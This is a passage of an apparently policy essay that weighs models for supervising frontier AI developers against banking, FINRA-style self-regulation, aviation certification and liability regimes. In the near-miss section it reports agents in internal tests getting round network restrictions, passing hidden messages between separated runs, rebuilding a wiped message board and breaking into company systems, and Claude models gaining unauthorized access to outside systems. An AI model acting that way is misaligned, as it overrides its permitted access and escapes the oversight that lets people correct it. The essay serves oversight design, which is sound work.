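Bank supervisors can therefore tolerate some mistakes. If they catch nine out of ten failing banks in time, the insurance fund can pay for the tenth. The same success rate would be unacceptable for AI supervisors if each fault they missed could cause an irreversible disaster.

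Supervision misses faults, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone and to act earlier than a bank supervisor would. Every other form of oversight also misses faults, so this is a poor reason to leave developers unsupervised. A supervisor of AI developers can also require extra safeguards where a bank supervisor would require capital.

The strength of the objection depends on whether serious faults usually cause smaller harms before a disaster. If they do, a supervisor will often have time to respond. If the disaster is the first visible sign, supervisors would have to restrict developers on much weaker evidence than bank examiners normally need.

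### No catastrophe to learn from

Bank examiners know from thousands of bank failures that fast growth, concentrated lending and uninsured deposits are warning signs. There has been no AI catastrophe, so nobody can say with the same confidence which weaknesses at a developer would lead to one.

Near misses are the best substitute. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarize a UN scientific panel's account of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

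Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A supervisor could collect such figures from every developer and learn which controls fail most often and how long companies take to notice.

Near misses may still be misleading, because the incidents that people stopped may differ from the ones they could not. The UN panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems. But experience has helped bank supervisors less than one might expect. Rising interest rates ruined many thrifts in the early 1980s, yet examiners still underrated the same risk at Silicon Valley Bank. A good test of an AI supervisor would be whether a fault that one developer reports keeps appearing at others.

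### Risk across the sector

Supervisors who examine developers one at a time can miss a danger that the developers share. Bank supervisors learned this in 2008, when it was prudent for each bank to sell falling assets but disastrous for all of them to sell at once.

Macroprudential policy deals with risks to the financial system as a whole. Officials test many banks against the same imagined recession and require extra capital from the largest. They can also raise a countercyclical capital buffer when lending grows unusually fast, and lower it in a downturn.

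In a paper written for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Mehta proposes a macroprudential system for the AI that developers use internally. Its first layer is meant to get warnings to people who can act on them. Developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's training. A government coordinator would rank the reports and pass each one to a group of specialists with a prepared plan, such as cutting a model off from the network.

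The second layer sets how strict a developer's controls must be, using three measures:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals. The formula is C × A × R, where C is the effective computing power used in training, A is how much the model can do by itself, and R is how many systems and people it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1.
- **Cumulative red-team hours** count the time experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, with more weight for independent testers and deeper access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface.
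- **The alignment robustness score** measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1.

A model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, with A at 0.5 and R at 0.1, has a compute-at-risk of 2 × 10^25. If the developer then gives it more freedom and connects it to more internal systems, raising A to 0.9 and R to 0.4, the figure rises about sevenfold although the model itself has not changed. A higher figure, too little testing or a low robustness score brings tighter controls, such as fewer tools, slower deployment or more outside audits.

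Controls would also tighten at every large developer when the developers' combined compute-at-risk rose quickly. Officials would have to respond publicly to an index of this growth but could choose how.

The first measure has a flaw because Mehta scales A and R against the most autonomous and most widely used models of the day. If every developer doubled its agents' autonomy at once, A would not change for any of them, and the measure would miss the sector-wide build-up of risk that a macroprudential system is supposed to detect. The index also uses capability tests and benchmark results, which might reveal some of the change, but a fixed scale would be safer.

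Mehta acknowledges that developers could game the measures and that the system might give false assurance. The system would start as a voluntary pilot, because neither US agency suggested as coordinator can compel developers to report.

**Correlated failure** among developers could result from a shared test. If three developers each use a different test, and each test has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent. If they all use the same test, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. The same method of bypassing safeguards might also work on several companies' models, or a break-in at a shared cloud provider might expose them all.

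Customers' AI systems could fail together too. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that financial firms' AI systems, even those from different suppliers, may react to news in the same way at almost the same time, so a crisis that once took days could unfold in minutes.

The reporting layer already looks useful, and examiners at each developer could supply many of the reports. The three measures are not ready to determine what a developer may do, but a supervisor could start collecting the figures they are based on.

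### An industry body under government oversight

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules. In July 2026 Thomas set out a detailed design for an AI equivalent.

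Any company with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to follow the body's rules. American developers would elect some of its governors, but independent governors would outnumber the elected ones by two or three. The body's staff would examine models throughout their lives, including models used only inside the company. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then to a government supervisor, and finally to a federal court. If the body failed to write an adequate rule when asked, the supervisor could write one.

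Thomas thinks the body would have two main advantages over an ordinary agency. It could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would never allow for civil servants. And the president could not dismiss its board, whereas the heads of most agencies lost their protection from dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A president could still pressure the body through the government supervisor, which would approve its rules and budget and could veto new governors.

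Much of the industry likes the idea. Google adopted a version in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in July that he wanted such a body running by the end of the year. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration had considered a similar plan. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, includes every major developer except xAI, but an article in Lawfare notes that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

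Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's record gives this view some support, because FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud. But SEC staff missed it too, so the case does not prove that public examiners would have done better.

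A self-regulatory body with only a few AI developers as members would be more exposed to their influence than FINRA, which oversees thousands of firms. Such a body would be most useful for writing technical standards quickly, with public examiners checking whether developers meet them.

### Testing before release

In June 2026, three months before he called for embedded evaluators, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Its power would be limited to these four risks, and there would be protections against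 political favouritism.

Like the MONITOR Act, aircraft-style certification would give officials a clear point at which to refuse approval but do little about a model the company is already using internally. It would need fewer staff than year-round examination. But aircraft engineers can draw on well-understood physics and decades of accident investigations, while AI testers are still working out what to measure.

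Government evaluators could do the testing, or the government could license private firms to do it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, favours a competitive market of independent verifiers, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But before 2008, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. An AI supervisor should therefore assign a tester to each developer instead of letting developers choose.

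Even in aviation, officials oversee factories and airlines continuously as well as approving designs. When they relied heavily on Boeing to check its own 737 MAX, two crashes killed 346 people.

### Disclosure and liability

The lightest model requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and lets victims sue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Disclosure laws in California and New York took effect in 2026. These laws cost the government little and do not require officials to decide whether an AI model is safe.

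Amodei supported disclosure laws in 2025, when he thought it was too early to know which binding rules would help. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify going further.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent any harm it could afford to pay for, but this incentive is much too weak for larger harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's owners can lose at most $500 billion. Their expected loss is therefore $5 billion, a twentieth of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized harms, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

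### Small competitors and uninformed officials

Sceptics have two objections to most of these models. The first is that the fixed costs of compliance protect the largest companies from competition. If meeting the rules costs $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue pays 2 per cent of it, while one with $50 billion pays 0.02 per cent. A three-month delay would also do more harm to a start-up with one AI model than to a company with several.

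The usual answer is to exempt small firms. The draft Great American AI Act applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, ArcaMax reported. Thomas adds that taking part would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. That argument is persuasive about paperwork, but less so about delays or rules that favour one company's way of working. Large developers also have an interest in where the threshold falls, and they would help write the rules through an industry body.

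Banking offers some evidence on whether supervision deters new firms. More than 100 new banks a year opened in the United States before the financial crisis, but only a handful a year opened in the first half of the 2010s. Federal Reserve economists attributed most of the fall to low interest rates and a weak economy, though many bankers blamed regulation. An AI supervisor should track whether new developers stop appearing just above its threshold.

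The second objection is that officials know too little to judge AI developers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that regulators mostly review events after they happen, using information and analysis from the firms themselves, and that few people have the expertise to understand these systems. Even financial regulators have been slow to gather basic facts. Only 24 per cent of the authorities in an international survey collected data on how financial firms use AI, according to PYMNTS.

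Regulators' ignorance is a stronger objection to detailed rules than to supervision, because examiners learn from the companies they visit. But even the developer's own researchers may be unable to answer some questions, such as whether a new training method will produce a model that hides its goals. A supervisor can then find out what the company doesn't know and ask why it wants to go ahead anyway.

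### Combining the models

| Model | Speed | Expertise | Power | Cost | With public supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body under government oversight | Can write rules faster than an agency | High, if it can match industry pay | Binding rules and penalties, subject to appeal | The industry pays | Can write standards for public examiners, but replaces them if it does the examining |
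| Aviation-style testing | Delays each release, and comes late for internal use | Needs specialist testers | Can block or reverse a release | A set of tests for each model | Can be combined |
| Disclosure and liability | Publication is quick, but lawsuits take years | Mostly the developers' own | Damages after harm has happened | Low for the government | Can be combined, but replaces it if Congress relies on it alone |
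| Macroprudential warnings | Fast, if developers report promptly | Specialists in each kind of threat | None in the pilot | Low at first | Needs supervisors to supply and check the data |

Aviation-style testing and supervision complement each other. Examiners who have followed a model through training would know which tests to distrust, and the release decision would give them a deadline. The government should make that decision, since a private tester with the power to block releases would need much the same legal controls as a government agency.

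Supervision might make it harder for victims to win lawsuits, because a developer whose supervisor raised no objection could argue that it had behaved reasonably. Congress could prevent this by stating that a supervisor's approval is not a defence. It would also have to decide whether victims could see examination reports. Keeping them secret, as bank law does, would hide some of the best evidence of what a developer knew. One compromise would be to keep examiners' opinions confidential but let courts order the company to hand over its own test results, incident records and internal warnings.
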